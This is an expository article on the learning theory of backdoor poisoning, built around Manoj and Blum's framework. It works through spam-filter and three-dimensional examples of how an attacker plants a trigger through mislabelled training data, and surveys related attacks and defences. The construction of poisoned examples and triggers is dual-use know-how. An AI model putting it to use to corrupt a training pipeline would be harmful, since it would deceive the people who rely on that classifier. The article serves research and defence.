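# Memorisation capacity and backdoor poisoning: which learning problems can be backdoored

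## Backdoor attacks and the learning theory needed to analyse them

A backdoor poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning classifier through its training data. The attacker chooses a mark, called the trigger, and adds examples that carry it and have a wrong label. A classifier trained on the poisoned data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misclassifies those with the trigger.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses a spam filter as an example. An attacker adds a mark that nobody will notice, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, to typical spam messages and gets them into the filter's training data with the label "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with that label. The attacker then adds the same mark to new spam, and most of it gets through.

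The filter's owner will probably not discover the backdoor by measuring accuracy. The normal test is to count the filter's mistakes on set-aside mail with known labels. That mail is ordinary and doesn't contain the attacker's mark, so the count stays low. Cruder kinds of poisoning, which make a classifier less accurate overall, do raise this count. Training error doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the filter fits the attacker's false labels as well as the true ones.

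### Early experiments and the idea of spare capacity

Manoj and Blum credit the first experimental demonstration to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. The attacker in that paper has more power than the spammer above, because it is an outside company that does all the training of the victim's neural network and returns the network with a backdoor in it. Gu and colleagues still planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training data, though in some runs they also had to change training settings such as the step size.

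Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. With that trigger they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave marked digits the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. In a second test the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored networks classified over 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

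Gu and colleagues explained why a backdoor might be possible by describing two networks side by side, one doing the real task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that selects between their outputs. An attacker cannot change the victim's architecture, so a single ordinary network has to do both jobs. Apparently it can, since they found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign networks that fired only when the sticker was present.

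Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, concluded that a successful backdoor implies that the network has "spare learning capacity". They tried to remove this capacity by deleting neurons that stay idle on clean inputs. This cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign network, with a loss of about four points of clean accuracy. They then defeated their own defence with an attack that puts the normal and the backdoored behaviour on the same neurons, so they added a short round of retraining on clean data after the pruning. A later attack, *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), withstood this kind of pruning, with clean accuracy falling further than the attack's success rate at every level of pruning.

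Both attacks and defences have since moved on, but measuring spare capacity remains a problem. Spare capacity looks like the right explanation for backdoors, but counting idle neurons is a poor way to measure it because an attacker can succeed without them. Statistical learning theory provides the concepts needed to define a better measure, which would depend only on the learning problem, that is, on which inputs occur and which classifiers the learner can choose.

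### The vocabulary, with two numbers per email

A filter might use only two numbers per message: x₁, the share of the message's words that come from a list of sales terms, and x₂, the share in capitals. Each message is then a point x = (x₁, x₂) in a square with sides of length one.

The *data distribution*, D, gives the probability that a message falls in each region of the square. The learner has access only to a sample of messages, each drawn independently from D, and not to D itself.

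A *classifier* is a function h that assigns one of two labels to every point, here +1 for spam and −1 for not spam. The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses. In this example H consists of halfspaces, which label every point on one side of a straight line as spam and every point on the other side as not spam. In symbols, h(x) = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), so the learner chooses a classifier by choosing the numbers w₁, w₂ and b.

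The *true labeller*, h*, gives every message its correct label. Suppose a message is spam exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1. Then h* is a halfspace too, and the learner could in principle pick it and never make a mistake. Learning theorists call a problem *realisable* when h* lies in H.

The *agnostic* setting does not assume realisability. The labels may follow any pattern, even the best classifier in H may err, and the classical guarantee needs a number of examples that grows like 1/ε² to get within ε of that classifier's error rate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in between, where a fixed rule determines every label but may lie outside H. Manoj and Blum assume realisability, so clean data always allow zero training error, and a learner who cannot reach zero has reason to suspect the data. To stay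 hidden, the attacker needs false labels that some classifier in H can fit together with all the true ones.

Two kinds of error need separate names. The *true error* of h is the probability that it disagrees with the true labeller on a fresh message:

err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ h*(x)], with x drawn from D.

The *training error* is the share of training examples whose given label differs from h's. The learner can compute only the training error.

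*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the rule of choosing any classifier in H with the smallest training error. Say the training set holds four messages: (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), which are not spam, and (0.7, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5), which are. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0.5 both separate them correctly, so ERM allows either. Four examples are too few to rule out the vertical line, although it mislabels a quarter of all mail if all points of the square are equally likely. For instance, it mislabels a message at (0.2, 0.9), which is spam written almost entirely in capitals.

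### How many examples are enough

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible H is. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number k such that H can label some set of k points in all 2ᵏ possible ways. Counting the members of H would not help, because H can be infinite, as it is for lines.

Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In d dimensions the VC dimension is d + 1, or d if the boundary has to pass through the origin.

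The other extreme is the class of all classifiers that label some finite list of points "spam" and everything else "not spam". Its VC dimension is infinite. A learner using it can memorise every spam message in the training set, reach zero training error, and still miss almost all new spam.

*Uniform convergence* links training error to true error. It means that, with a large enough sample, all classifiers in H simultaneously have training errors close to their true errors. The guarantee has to cover all of H because the learner picks a classifier after seeing the data, and might pick one whose training error happens to be much lower than its true error.

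In the realisable case one can see where the sample size comes from. Fix a classifier whose true error exceeds ε. The chance that it makes no mistake on m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If H had only N members, the chance that any bad one survives would be at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

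For an infinite class, the VC dimension replaces ln N, because a class of small VC dimension can produce few labellings of any finite sample. Ten points have 1,024 possible labellings, but a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 176 of them. This maximum grows only polynomially with the sample size, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, sets out the resulting bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H without training errors has true error at most ε once the sample size is of order

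(VC(H)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

In the worst case, every learner needs at least order (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. This lower bound and the upper bound above differ by a factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke removed this factor with a learner that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, but such a vote need not belong to H. For learners that must output a member of H, as ERM does, the factor cannot be removed in general, as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) notes.

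Manoj and Blum state their theorems for ERM with the shorter expression (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε, so their counts are best read as correct up to a factor of log(1/ε). The factor affects how many examples an attack takes, but not whether an attack exists.

For the two-number filter with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the shorter expression gives about 600 messages and the longer one about 1,700, both before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of messages required. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5%, by cutting δ to 0.005, adds only about 230.

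This account does not fit the neural networks of the early experiments well. Ben-David and colleagues note that deep networks can match their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random, and Manoj and Blum concede that VC arguments do not explain why such networks do well on new data. The theory applies well to simpler classes such as halfspaces.

### Two samples in one training set

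The training set now contains ordinary messages with true labels and the attacker's marked spam, which is labelled "not spam". If some classifier in H fits all of this data without error, ERM will return a classifier that does.

The guarantee for a classifier with no training errors applies separately to the two parts of the training set. For the ordinary part, it implies that the filter has low error on ordinary mail. The attacker's examples are an independent sample from the distribution of marked spam, so if we treat the attacker's labels as correct, the same theorem implies that the filter passes nearly all marked spam, including messages that were not in the training set. Manoj and Blum finish their first attack proof with this step.

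The attack therefore depends on H containing a classifier that fits both parts. Suppose that ordinary mail in the two-number filter can fall anywhere in the square. A halfspace that classifies all of it correctly must have the same boundary as h*. The attacker then seems unable to plant a backdoor, because the mark may not change a message's true label, so marked spam stays on the spam side of the boundary and the filter blocks it.

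The situation changes if the filter also uses a third number, the count of some rare character that never appears in ordinary mail. Spam marked with that character lies at points to which D gives probability zero, so a filter can classify all ordinary mail correctly and still give marked spam either label.

In a talk in October 2021, Manoj and Blum asked how to tell whether a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoor poisoning. They proposed using a single number, the memorisation capacity. They have to use it to explain why some problems, like the three-number filter, can be backdoored. The harder question is whether any problem, even one as restricted as the two-number filter, provably cannot be backdoored.

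## What counts as a successful backdoor: the formal framework

Whether an attacker can backdoor a learning problem depends on what the attacker may do and on what counts as success. Manoj and Blum define both before they prove anything. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), repeats their definitions almost word for word.

### Patch functions

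The attacker marks inputs with a *patch function*, which maps any input x to another input, patch(x). The simplest patch functions are additive: patch(x) = x + η, where the fixed vector η is the trigger. A patch function can also treat some inputs differently from others. In one construction, Manoj and Blum add the trigger only to inputs that don't already have the target label.

The mark can be visible, but it must leave the true label unchanged. If a spammer edits a message until it is no longer spam, the filter classifies it correctly by letting it through, so there is no attack.

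Manoj and Blum define a stronger and a weaker version of this requirement. A patch function is *fully consistent* with h* if h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that never occur in ordinary data. It is *consistent with probability one* if the equation holds with probability one for an input drawn from D. Their theorems require only the weaker version.

A linear true labeller has the form h*(x) = sign(⟨w*, x⟩), where ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of the coordinates of x weighted by w*. If the trigger η is orthogonal to w*, then ⟨w*, η⟩ = 0, and so ⟨w*, x + η⟩ = ⟨w*, x⟩. The trigger moves every input parallel to the boundary, so no input changes sides and the patch function is fully consistent. In the two-number spam filter, where a message is spam when x₁ + x₂ > 1, the trigger (0.1, −0.1) adds sales terms and removes capitals but leaves the sum unchanged.

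A trigger may also point towards the boundary if it is shorter than the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest ordinary data point. Suppose no ordinary message lies within 0.1 of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The trigger (−0.05, −0.05) is about 0.07 long, so it cannot move an ordinary message across the line. It would move a message at (0.53, 0.52) across, because the sum of the coordinates would fall from 1.05 to 0.95, but ordinary mail contains no such message. The trigger is therefore consistent with probability one but not fully consistent.

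Each learning problem has a class of allowed patch functions, such as all additive triggers below a certain length. The class always includes the patch function that changes nothing, so a classifier that resists every allowed patch also classifies unmarked inputs correctly.

### Who knows what

The framework assumes that the attacker knows the data distribution D, the true labeller h* and the class of allowed patch functions. A real attacker, such as a spammer, would not know this much. This assumption strengthens proofs that a problem is safe, since a problem that resists this attacker also resists a less informed one. But it makes proofs that an attack exists less informative about real attacks, because a real attacker may be unable to find the attack.

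The attacker's actions are more limited. The attacker chooses a target label t, an allowed patch function and a number m, then draws m random inputs whose true label is not t, applies the patch function to them, labels them t and adds them to the training set. The attacker cannot pick the most useful inputs, alter or remove clean examples, or interfere with training.

The learner has a sample from D mixed with the attacker's examples. It knows which patch functions the rules allow, but not h* or which patch the attacker chose. The allowed patches have to be consistent with h*, so the list of them is a clue about h*. If the list consisted of all triggers orthogonal to w*, the learner could work out the direction of the boundary. Manoj and Blum have a milder case in mind, in which h* has a large margin and the list contains all short triggers, so it reveals little more than the size of the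 margin. ERM doesn't use the list, so the list matters only when the learner tries to defend against the attack.

In the later paper *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows less, only rough facts such as a bound on the size of the inputs, the number of training examples and the learning algorithm. With high probability, this attacker can backdoor a linear classifier using a single poisoned example. However, Peinemann and colleagues also relax Manoj and Blum's other rules. The poisoned example is an artificial point in a random direction instead of a marked ordinary input, and the patch function need not preserve the true label. Their result therefore doesn't show that Manoj and Blum's attacker could succeed with so little knowledge.

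### The three conditions for success

Fix a tolerated error rate ε_adv and a failure probability δ. Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful if it meets three conditions:

1. *Wrong labels.* Every poisoned example has the form (patch(x), t), and its true label is not t: h*(patch(x)) ≠ t.
2. *Perfect fit.* Some classifier in H makes no error on the clean and poisoned examples together.
3. *Any amount of clean data.* For every size of the clean sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM returns a classifier ĥ with P[ĥ(patch(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_adv, where x is a random ordinary input whose true label is not t.

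The wrong-label condition excludes marks that change an example's true label, as when the spammer deletes the sales pitch. It also excludes attacks that use only correctly labelled examples.

The perfect-fit condition is meant to keep the attack hidden, because a training error that stays above zero would make the learner suspicious. Manoj and Blum state this as a requirement that ERM alone should not reveal the corruption.

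The two-number filter shows why the definition has to include the amount of clean data. The four clean messages from the earlier ERM example are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), which are not spam, and (0.7, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5), which are spam. The attacker draws another spam message at (0.7, 0.6), adds the trigger (0.1, −0.1), and submits the result, (0.8, 0.5), as "not spam". The line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.85 separates all five messages as labelled, so the attack has gone unnoticed so far.

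Now the learner receives another ordinary spam message, at (0.7, 0.5). The poisoned example lies halfway between this message and the one at (0.9, 0.5). No line can separate it from both, so every halfspace now makes a training error. The attack worked only because clean data were scarce, and the condition on clean data excludes such attacks. The attacker also has to choose m without knowing how much clean data the learner will collect, so the attacker cannot count on poisoning any fixed share of the training set.

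The same condition excludes plain label-flipping, where the attacker uses the patch that changes nothing and submits ordinary spam labelled "not spam". Manoj and Blum's assumption that each label has a probability of at least 1/50 helps here. Under this assumption, a filter that passes 99% of spam has a true error of at least 1.98%, but a learner with enough clean data and no training errors will have a lower true error. If spam could be arbitrarily rare, a filter might miss nearly all of it with hardly any effect on its overall error rate.

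None of the three conditions explicitly requires good performance on ordinary inputs, although this is an essential part of the usual idea of a backdoor. When the clean sample is large, good performance follows from the perfect fit by uniform convergence. When the clean sample is small, an attack can satisfy all three conditions and still produce a filter that performs poorly on ordinary inputs as well as backdoored ones.

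The definition takes the probability δ over the draw of the clean sample. But how the classifier treats new marked inputs depends on whether the poisoned sample is representative, so Manoj and Blum's main attack theorem takes the probability over the poisoned sample instead.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) defines success differently, by comparing the average loss of the poisoned model with that of a clean one.

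### Why it matters that the learner uses ERM

ERM may return any classifier with the fewest training errors, so an attack has to work against all of them. In the three-number filter, clean data don't determine how the filter treats the rare character, so it might pass marked spam even without poisoning. Adding the attacker's examples makes the filter almost certain to pass it.

A learner can sometimes detect the attack by requiring more than a low error count. Suppose the learner knows the margin γ and accepts only a weight vector w of length at most 1/γ that gives every example labelled spam a score ⟨w, x⟩ of at least 1 and every other example a score of at most −1. Suppose also that triggers have length at most γ. For the filter to classify ordinary spam correctly and pass marked spam, the score must drop by at least 2 when the attacker adds the trigger. But a trigger of length γ can change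 the score by at most γ · (1/γ) = 1. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough clean and enough poisoned examples, no such weight vector fits the training set, so the learner knows that something is wrong. Their results about which problems an attacker can backdoor apply to learners who don't make this check.

### Similar attacks outside the definition

Researchers study several other attacks that resemble backdoor poisoning, and some of them also go by the name "backdoor".

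An *adversarial example* is an input that someone alters at test time so that a normally trained classifier gets it wrong. The attacker has to find a weakness that already exists, whereas in backdoor poisoning the attacker creates one by tampering with the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also points out that backdoors installed by a malicious trainer require a secret key to exploit, while anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example.

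In *clean-label poisoning*, every poisoned example has its correct label. The attacker might add the trigger only to pictures of cats, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with "cat". Someone checking the labels would find no mistakes. Clean-label attacks may be weaker than attacks that use false labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1.5% of the training images for a classifier with a clean accuracy of about 87%. Two attacks with false labels cut its accuracy on images with the trigger to 20% and 50%, but a clean-label attack only cut it to 76%.

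Some attackers want the model to err on one particular test input. Peinemann and colleagues mention such an attack that needed a single poisoned example and succeeded every time against a pretrained network that the victim adapted to a new task. Manoj and Blum would not count this as a success, because their attacker has to make the classifier mislabel nearly all marked inputs of a whole class. They draw a similar contrast with *Attack of the Tails*, in which Hongyi Wang and colleagues (2020) target only unusual inputs.

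Wang and colleagues distinguish three routes to a backdoor: poisoning the training data, poisoning the data while also interfering with the training, and, for an attacker with enough access, modifying the model's weights directly. Manoj and Blum consider only data poisoning. The route affects how well the attacker can hide. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one.

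An attacker who can only poison data has no such cryptographic advantage over the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves this under a few assumptions. The result holds because the victim's own algorithm has to learn the backdoor from examples. If the rule that recognises the trigger is easy to learn, a defender can learn it too, from no more examples than the attacker used. No efficient poisoning attack can install a rule that is computationally infeasible to learn.

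### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

The framework treats the trigger as separate from the real content of an input. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can make this separation from the data alone. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers and try to remove them with methods from robust statistics. These methods require some knowledge of the clean distribution's shape, for instance that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and nobody has such knowledge for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without it, a trigger is just another feature of the data, like a background or a cat's ears.

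They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained classifier was then biased towards "cat" whenever they put a hat on something else. To catch this attack, a defence would have to flag correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats. In the second, they didn't change the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a test picture was enough to make the classifier answer "tennis ball", so the model behaved as if it had a backdoor even though nobody had attacked it.

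It follows, in their view, that every defence relies on an assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker can get around the defence by violating that assumption. Some defences look for small triggers, for example, so an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, an assumption that fails for some clean-label attacks.

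Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when the training set contains exactly k examples with that feature. A high output means that the model confidently gives the example its training label. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example with the feature. If there are p poisoned examples, they assume that at k = αp the trigger is stronger, by some fixed amount, than every other feature that occurs p times. Here α is the share of the data that they use to train each test model.

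Their argument for this is that a model trained on no poisoned examples does not respond to the trigger, while a model trained on all p responds strongly. So at some point between 0 and p, adding one more poisoned example must have a large effect. And if another feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

This shows that the trigger is strong for some k, but not that it is strong at αp. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this gap in their own tests. They tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and for each attack trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The poisoned images stood out clearly in seven of the attacks, but not in the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the poison was already enough to give that backdoor its full effect, so one more poisoned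 example changed nothing. They fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% instead. But they found the problem by looking at how the models responded to the poisoned images, and a real defender doesn't know which images those are.

With that correction, removing the most suspicious examples and retraining brought accuracy on marked images within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in all eight cases. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

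Manoj and Blum's framework can partly answer the objection, because its first question is whether an attack exists, and that can be settled without recognising a trigger. Neither demonstration is an attack under the framework's definition, since the cats in hats have correct labels and the tennis ball involves no poisoned data. An attacker could come closer by adding pictures of dogs in hats labelled "cat". But people do photograph dogs in hats, so if the marked pictures resemble those photographs, a learner who collects enough clean data will see many similar pictures labelled "dog", and the attack will fail. Roughly speaking, the framework uses probability to separate usable triggers, which produce inputs that never appear in ordinary data, from natural features, which eventually do appear there.

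A defender cannot apply this test, because no finite sample is enough to distinguish an input that never occurs from one that occurs once in ten million. The framework also assumes that h* gives a correct label even to inputs that never occur, and people may well disagree about the correct label for a picture of a dog with a tennis ball pasted over it. The objection therefore holds for detection. Manoj and Blum's own detection method assumes that the learner knows in advance every patch the attacker might use, which is the kind of assumption Khaddaj and colleagues say is unavoidable.

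## How to build an attack when the data leaves some directions unused

The three-number spam filter seemed vulnerable because ordinary mail never contains the rare character that its third number counts. Manoj and Blum use this idea to build explicit attacks on a large family of classifiers. For each attack, they write down a classifier that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so ERM must also return one that fits both.

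### A worked case in three dimensions

Suppose each input is a point x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) and all ordinary data lie in the plane x₃ = 0. The true label is the sign of x₁, so the true weights are w* = (1, 0, 0). Ordinary points have |x₁| between 1 and 2, so the margin is at least 1. The learner chooses among halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, so it has to find three weights.

The attacker wants negative points to receive the label +1 and chooses the trigger η = (0, 0, 1). This trigger is orthogonal to w*, so adding it to a point doesn't change the point's true label. The attacker takes a negative point such as (−1.5, 0.7, 0), adds the trigger to get (−1.5, 0.7, 1), and submits the result with the label +1.

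The weights (1, 0, 4) fit all of the data. On an ordinary point the third weight multiplies zero, so the score is x₁, the same as under the true weights. On a marked negative the score is x₁ + 4, which is at least −2 + 4 = 2, so the classifier labels it positive.

| Input | True label | Score with (1, 0, 0) | Score with (1, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.7, 0) | + | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1.5, 0.7, 0) | − | −1.5 | −1.5 |
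| (1.5, 0.7, 1), marked | + | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| (−1.5, 0.7, 1), marked | − | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The true boundary is the upright plane x₁ = 0, but the weights (1, 0, 4) give the tilted plane x₁ + 4x₃ = 0. Both planes cut the data plane in the same line, and the learner can determine only that line from ordinary data. At height x₃ = 1, where the marked points lie, the tilted boundary runs along x₁ = −4, so all marked negatives are on its positive side.

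In the two-number filter, one extra spam message ruined the attack because the poisoned example then lay halfway between two ordinary spam messages. Here, a marked point has x₃ = 1, so it can't lie between ordinary points, which all have x₃ = 0. No amount of clean data can therefore rule out the tilt.

ERM may return weights other than (1, 0, 4). Suppose the first two weights are 1 and 0, and the attacker's examples have first coordinates −1.2, −1.5 and −1.9. Any third weight above 1.9 fits these examples. If the third weight is 1.91, a new marked negative with x₁ = −1.95 has a score of −0.04, and the backdoor fails on it. If the first coordinates of negative points are spread evenly between −2 and −1, the backdoor fails on 9% of marked negatives. With more poisoned examples, one will probably be closer to −2, which shrinks this share. The definition of a successful attack therefore includes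 a tolerated error rate, ε_adv.

### The general theorem

The same construction works for classifiers that use more complicated features than coordinates. In their Theorem 3, Manoj and Blum start from a list of feature functions v₁, …, v_N, each of which turns an input into a number. The learner's classifiers take the sign of a weighted sum of these features:

h(x) = sign(a₁v₁(x) + … + a_N v_N(x)).

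The weighted sums form a vector space of functions. Some features are zero on all ordinary data, and U denotes the set of the others, the used features. The true labeller is h*(x) = sign(v*(x)), where v* is a weighted sum of used features only. This is an assumption only about marked inputs, because the weight on an unused feature has no effect on ordinary inputs. In the spam filter, it means that the rare character does not affect whether a message is spam.

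The patch function has to meet three conditions, each with probability one for an input drawn from D:

1. *It leaves every used feature unchanged.* The true label then stays the same as well.
2. *It gives some unused feature v_j a non-zero value.* The learner can then tell marked inputs from ordinary ones.
3. *The value of v_j has the same sign on all marked inputs.* If the patch raised v_j on some inputs and lowered it on others, a weight on v_j that pushed some marked inputs towards the target label would push the rest away from it.

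Manoj and Blum state the same-sign condition for all features, but their proof uses it only for v_j. Requiring it for all features would exclude the three-dimensional example, where x₁ takes both signs.

The patch can rearrange the input without adding anything to it. For example, a spam filter might use word counts as features, plus one feature that equals 1 if the message ends in "the" and 0 otherwise. If every message contains "the" but no ordinary message ends in it, the attacker can move one "the" to the end. The word counts stay the same and the last feature changes from 0 to 1, so the patch meets all three conditions.

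To write down the poisoned classifier, assume that v_j is positive on marked inputs (if it is negative, use −v_j instead). Let R be the largest absolute score |v*(x)| among the inputs that the attacker marked, and let b be the smallest value of v_j on the resulting poisoned examples. For a target label t, which is +1 or −1, the classifier is

ĥ(x) = sign( v*(x) + t · (2R/b) · v_j(x) ).

On an ordinary input, v_j(x) = 0 and ĥ agrees with h*. On a poisoned example, the patch leaves v*(x) unchanged, so this term contributes at most R against the target label. The other term contributes at least 2R in favour of the target label, because v_j is at least b, so the sum has the sign t. In the three-dimensional example, R is at most 2 and b = 1, which gives the weight of 4, though any weight above 2 would have been enough.

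The published proof has two small errors, neither of which affects the result. Manoj and Blum take R over the clean sample, but a marked input could have a larger score, so R has to cover the marked inputs. They also require the features to be orthonormal with respect to D, which means each must have an average square of 1 on ordinary data. An unused feature has an average square of zero, so it can't meet this condition, but the proof works without this condition.

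Because R and b come from a finite sample, the extra weight is always finite, even if the scores of ordinary inputs have no upper limit.

### Why fitting the sample is enough

The classifier ĥ is needed only to prove that zero training error is possible. Because it is possible, ERM must return some classifier with no training errors, though this may well not be ĥ. The attacker never has to compute ĥ.

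As with the spam filter, the sample-size guarantee then applies separately to the clean and the poisoned examples. If both groups are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the classifier misclassifies at most a fraction ε_clean of clean inputs and fails to give the target label to at most a fraction ε_adv of marked inputs. Using δ/2 instead of δ in each guarantee reduces the overall failure probability to δ and changes only the constants.

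The size of the clean sample affects only the error on ordinary inputs. The attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples regardless of how much clean data there is, so they can be a tiny share of a large training set.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the theorem implies that if inputs have d dimensions but ordinary data lie in a subspace of dimension s < d, any non-zero vector η orthogonal to that subspace works as a trigger.

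To derive this from the general theorem, choose new coordinate axes. The first s axes are perpendicular unit vectors that span the data subspace, the next one points along η, and the rest complete the set. The features are the coordinates of x along these axes. Adding η changes none of the first s coordinates, so the patch leaves the used features alone. The coordinate along η is zero for every ordinary input and equals the length ‖η‖ for every marked one, so it is never zero and always has the same sign. With these features, the poisoned classifier has the weight vector

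w = w* + t · (2R/‖η‖²) · η.

Setting R = 2, t = +1 and η = (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 4) again.

Peinemann and colleagues list possible sources of unused directions in real data, such as pixels that never change and categorical attributes that have the same value in every record. An unused direction can also combine several coordinates. Suppose a filter records the number of words in a message's subject line, the number in its body, and the total. All three numbers vary from message to message, but the first two always add up to the third, so the direction (1, 1, −1) is unused, and an attacker who can falsify the total can use it as a trigger.

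The trigger can also be very short, because the formula for w gives a larger weight to make up for it. For example, the trigger (0, 0, 0.01) needs a third weight of 400 instead of 4. ERM puts no limit on the size of the weights, so either is allowed. Wang and colleagues also show, under their own definition of success, that an arbitrarily small trigger can work if the clean data have no spread in some direction. They find that if the data follow a Gaussian distribution and vary in every direction, the best trigger points in the direction of smallest variance.

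A backdoor can fail against learners that prefer small weights, and some of these learners can detect the attack. Suppose the attacker poisons the three-dimensional problem with the longer trigger (0, 0, 10). A third weight just above 0.2 is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so a learner that keeps weights small will stop near that value. If the attacker can only apply the shorter trigger (0, 0, 1) to new inputs, the backdoor fails because the trigger adds only about 0.2 to scores between −2 and −1, which stay negative.

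In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for linear models with a penalty on large weights. They fix the strength of the test-time trigger and vary the strength of the training trigger. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then declines. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with 5% of its training images poisoned. For the penalised linear models too, they find that the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least. In Manoj and Blum's framework, the attacker uses the same patch for training and testing, so the two triggers always have the same strength.

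### A random trigger

Up to this point the attacker has needed to know which directions are unused. In their Theorem 5, Manoj and Blum show that this knowledge is unnecessary if the inputs have enough dimensions. The attacker can draw a trigger at random from all vectors of length 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ the attack succeeds, provided that d is at least of order

s · log(s/δ) / γ²,

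where γ is the margin of the true labeller.

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost orthogonal to any fixed low-dimensional subspace. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared coordinate is 1/d on average. This is true for any set of perpendicular axes, including one whose first s axes span the data subspace. The projection of a random unit-length trigger onto that subspace therefore has an average squared length of s/d, a fact that *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2003) uses in a different context. With s = 10 and d = 1,000, the projection is typically about 0.1 long, so almost all of the trigger lies outside the subspace.

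The projection can be longer than its average, so Manoj and Blum bound the probability that it exceeds γ. Let a₁, …, a_s be perpendicular unit vectors that span the data subspace.

1. For each aᵢ, the probability that |⟨η, aᵢ⟩| reaches γ/√s is at most 2·exp(−γ²d/(C²s)), where C is a fixed constant.
2. The probability that this happens for at least one of the s vectors is at most s times as large.
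3. If it happens for none of them, the squared length of the projection is at most s · (γ²/s) = γ², so the projection is no longer than γ.
4. Setting the total failure probability to δ/2 and solving for d gives d = C² · s · ln(4s/δ) / γ².

Every ordinary point is at least γ away from the boundary, so a projection no longer than γ cannot move one across it. The random trigger is therefore consistent with probability one, and the part of it outside the subspace has length at least √(1 − γ²).

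For s = 10, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 10 · ln(4,000)/0.25, or about 330, times the constant C². Manoj and Blum don't give a value for C, so the result is more useful for seeing how the requirement grows than for calculating its size. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, while cutting δ to 0.001 adds only about 92 to the 330.

In his thesis, Manoj improves the requirement to order (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For the same numbers, this is about 58 times another unstated constant. He bounds the length of the whole projection instead of bounding its s coordinates one by one. The average length is at most of order √(s/d). Moving the trigger changes the length of its projection by no more than the distance moved, and a function with this property is close to its average at most points on a high-dimensional sphere. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the length exceeds its average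 by at most order √(log(1/δ)/d).

A bound from Dasgupta and Gupta has no hidden constants. For any β > 1, the probability that the squared length of the projection reaches β times its average is at most exp((s/2)(1 − β + ln β)). For s = 10, this means 122 dimensions are enough to keep the projection shorter than 0.5 with probability 99%. An MNIST image has far more dimensions, with 784 pixels, but real images may not lie in a 10-dimensional subspace.

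### A gap in the proof, and a weaker requirement

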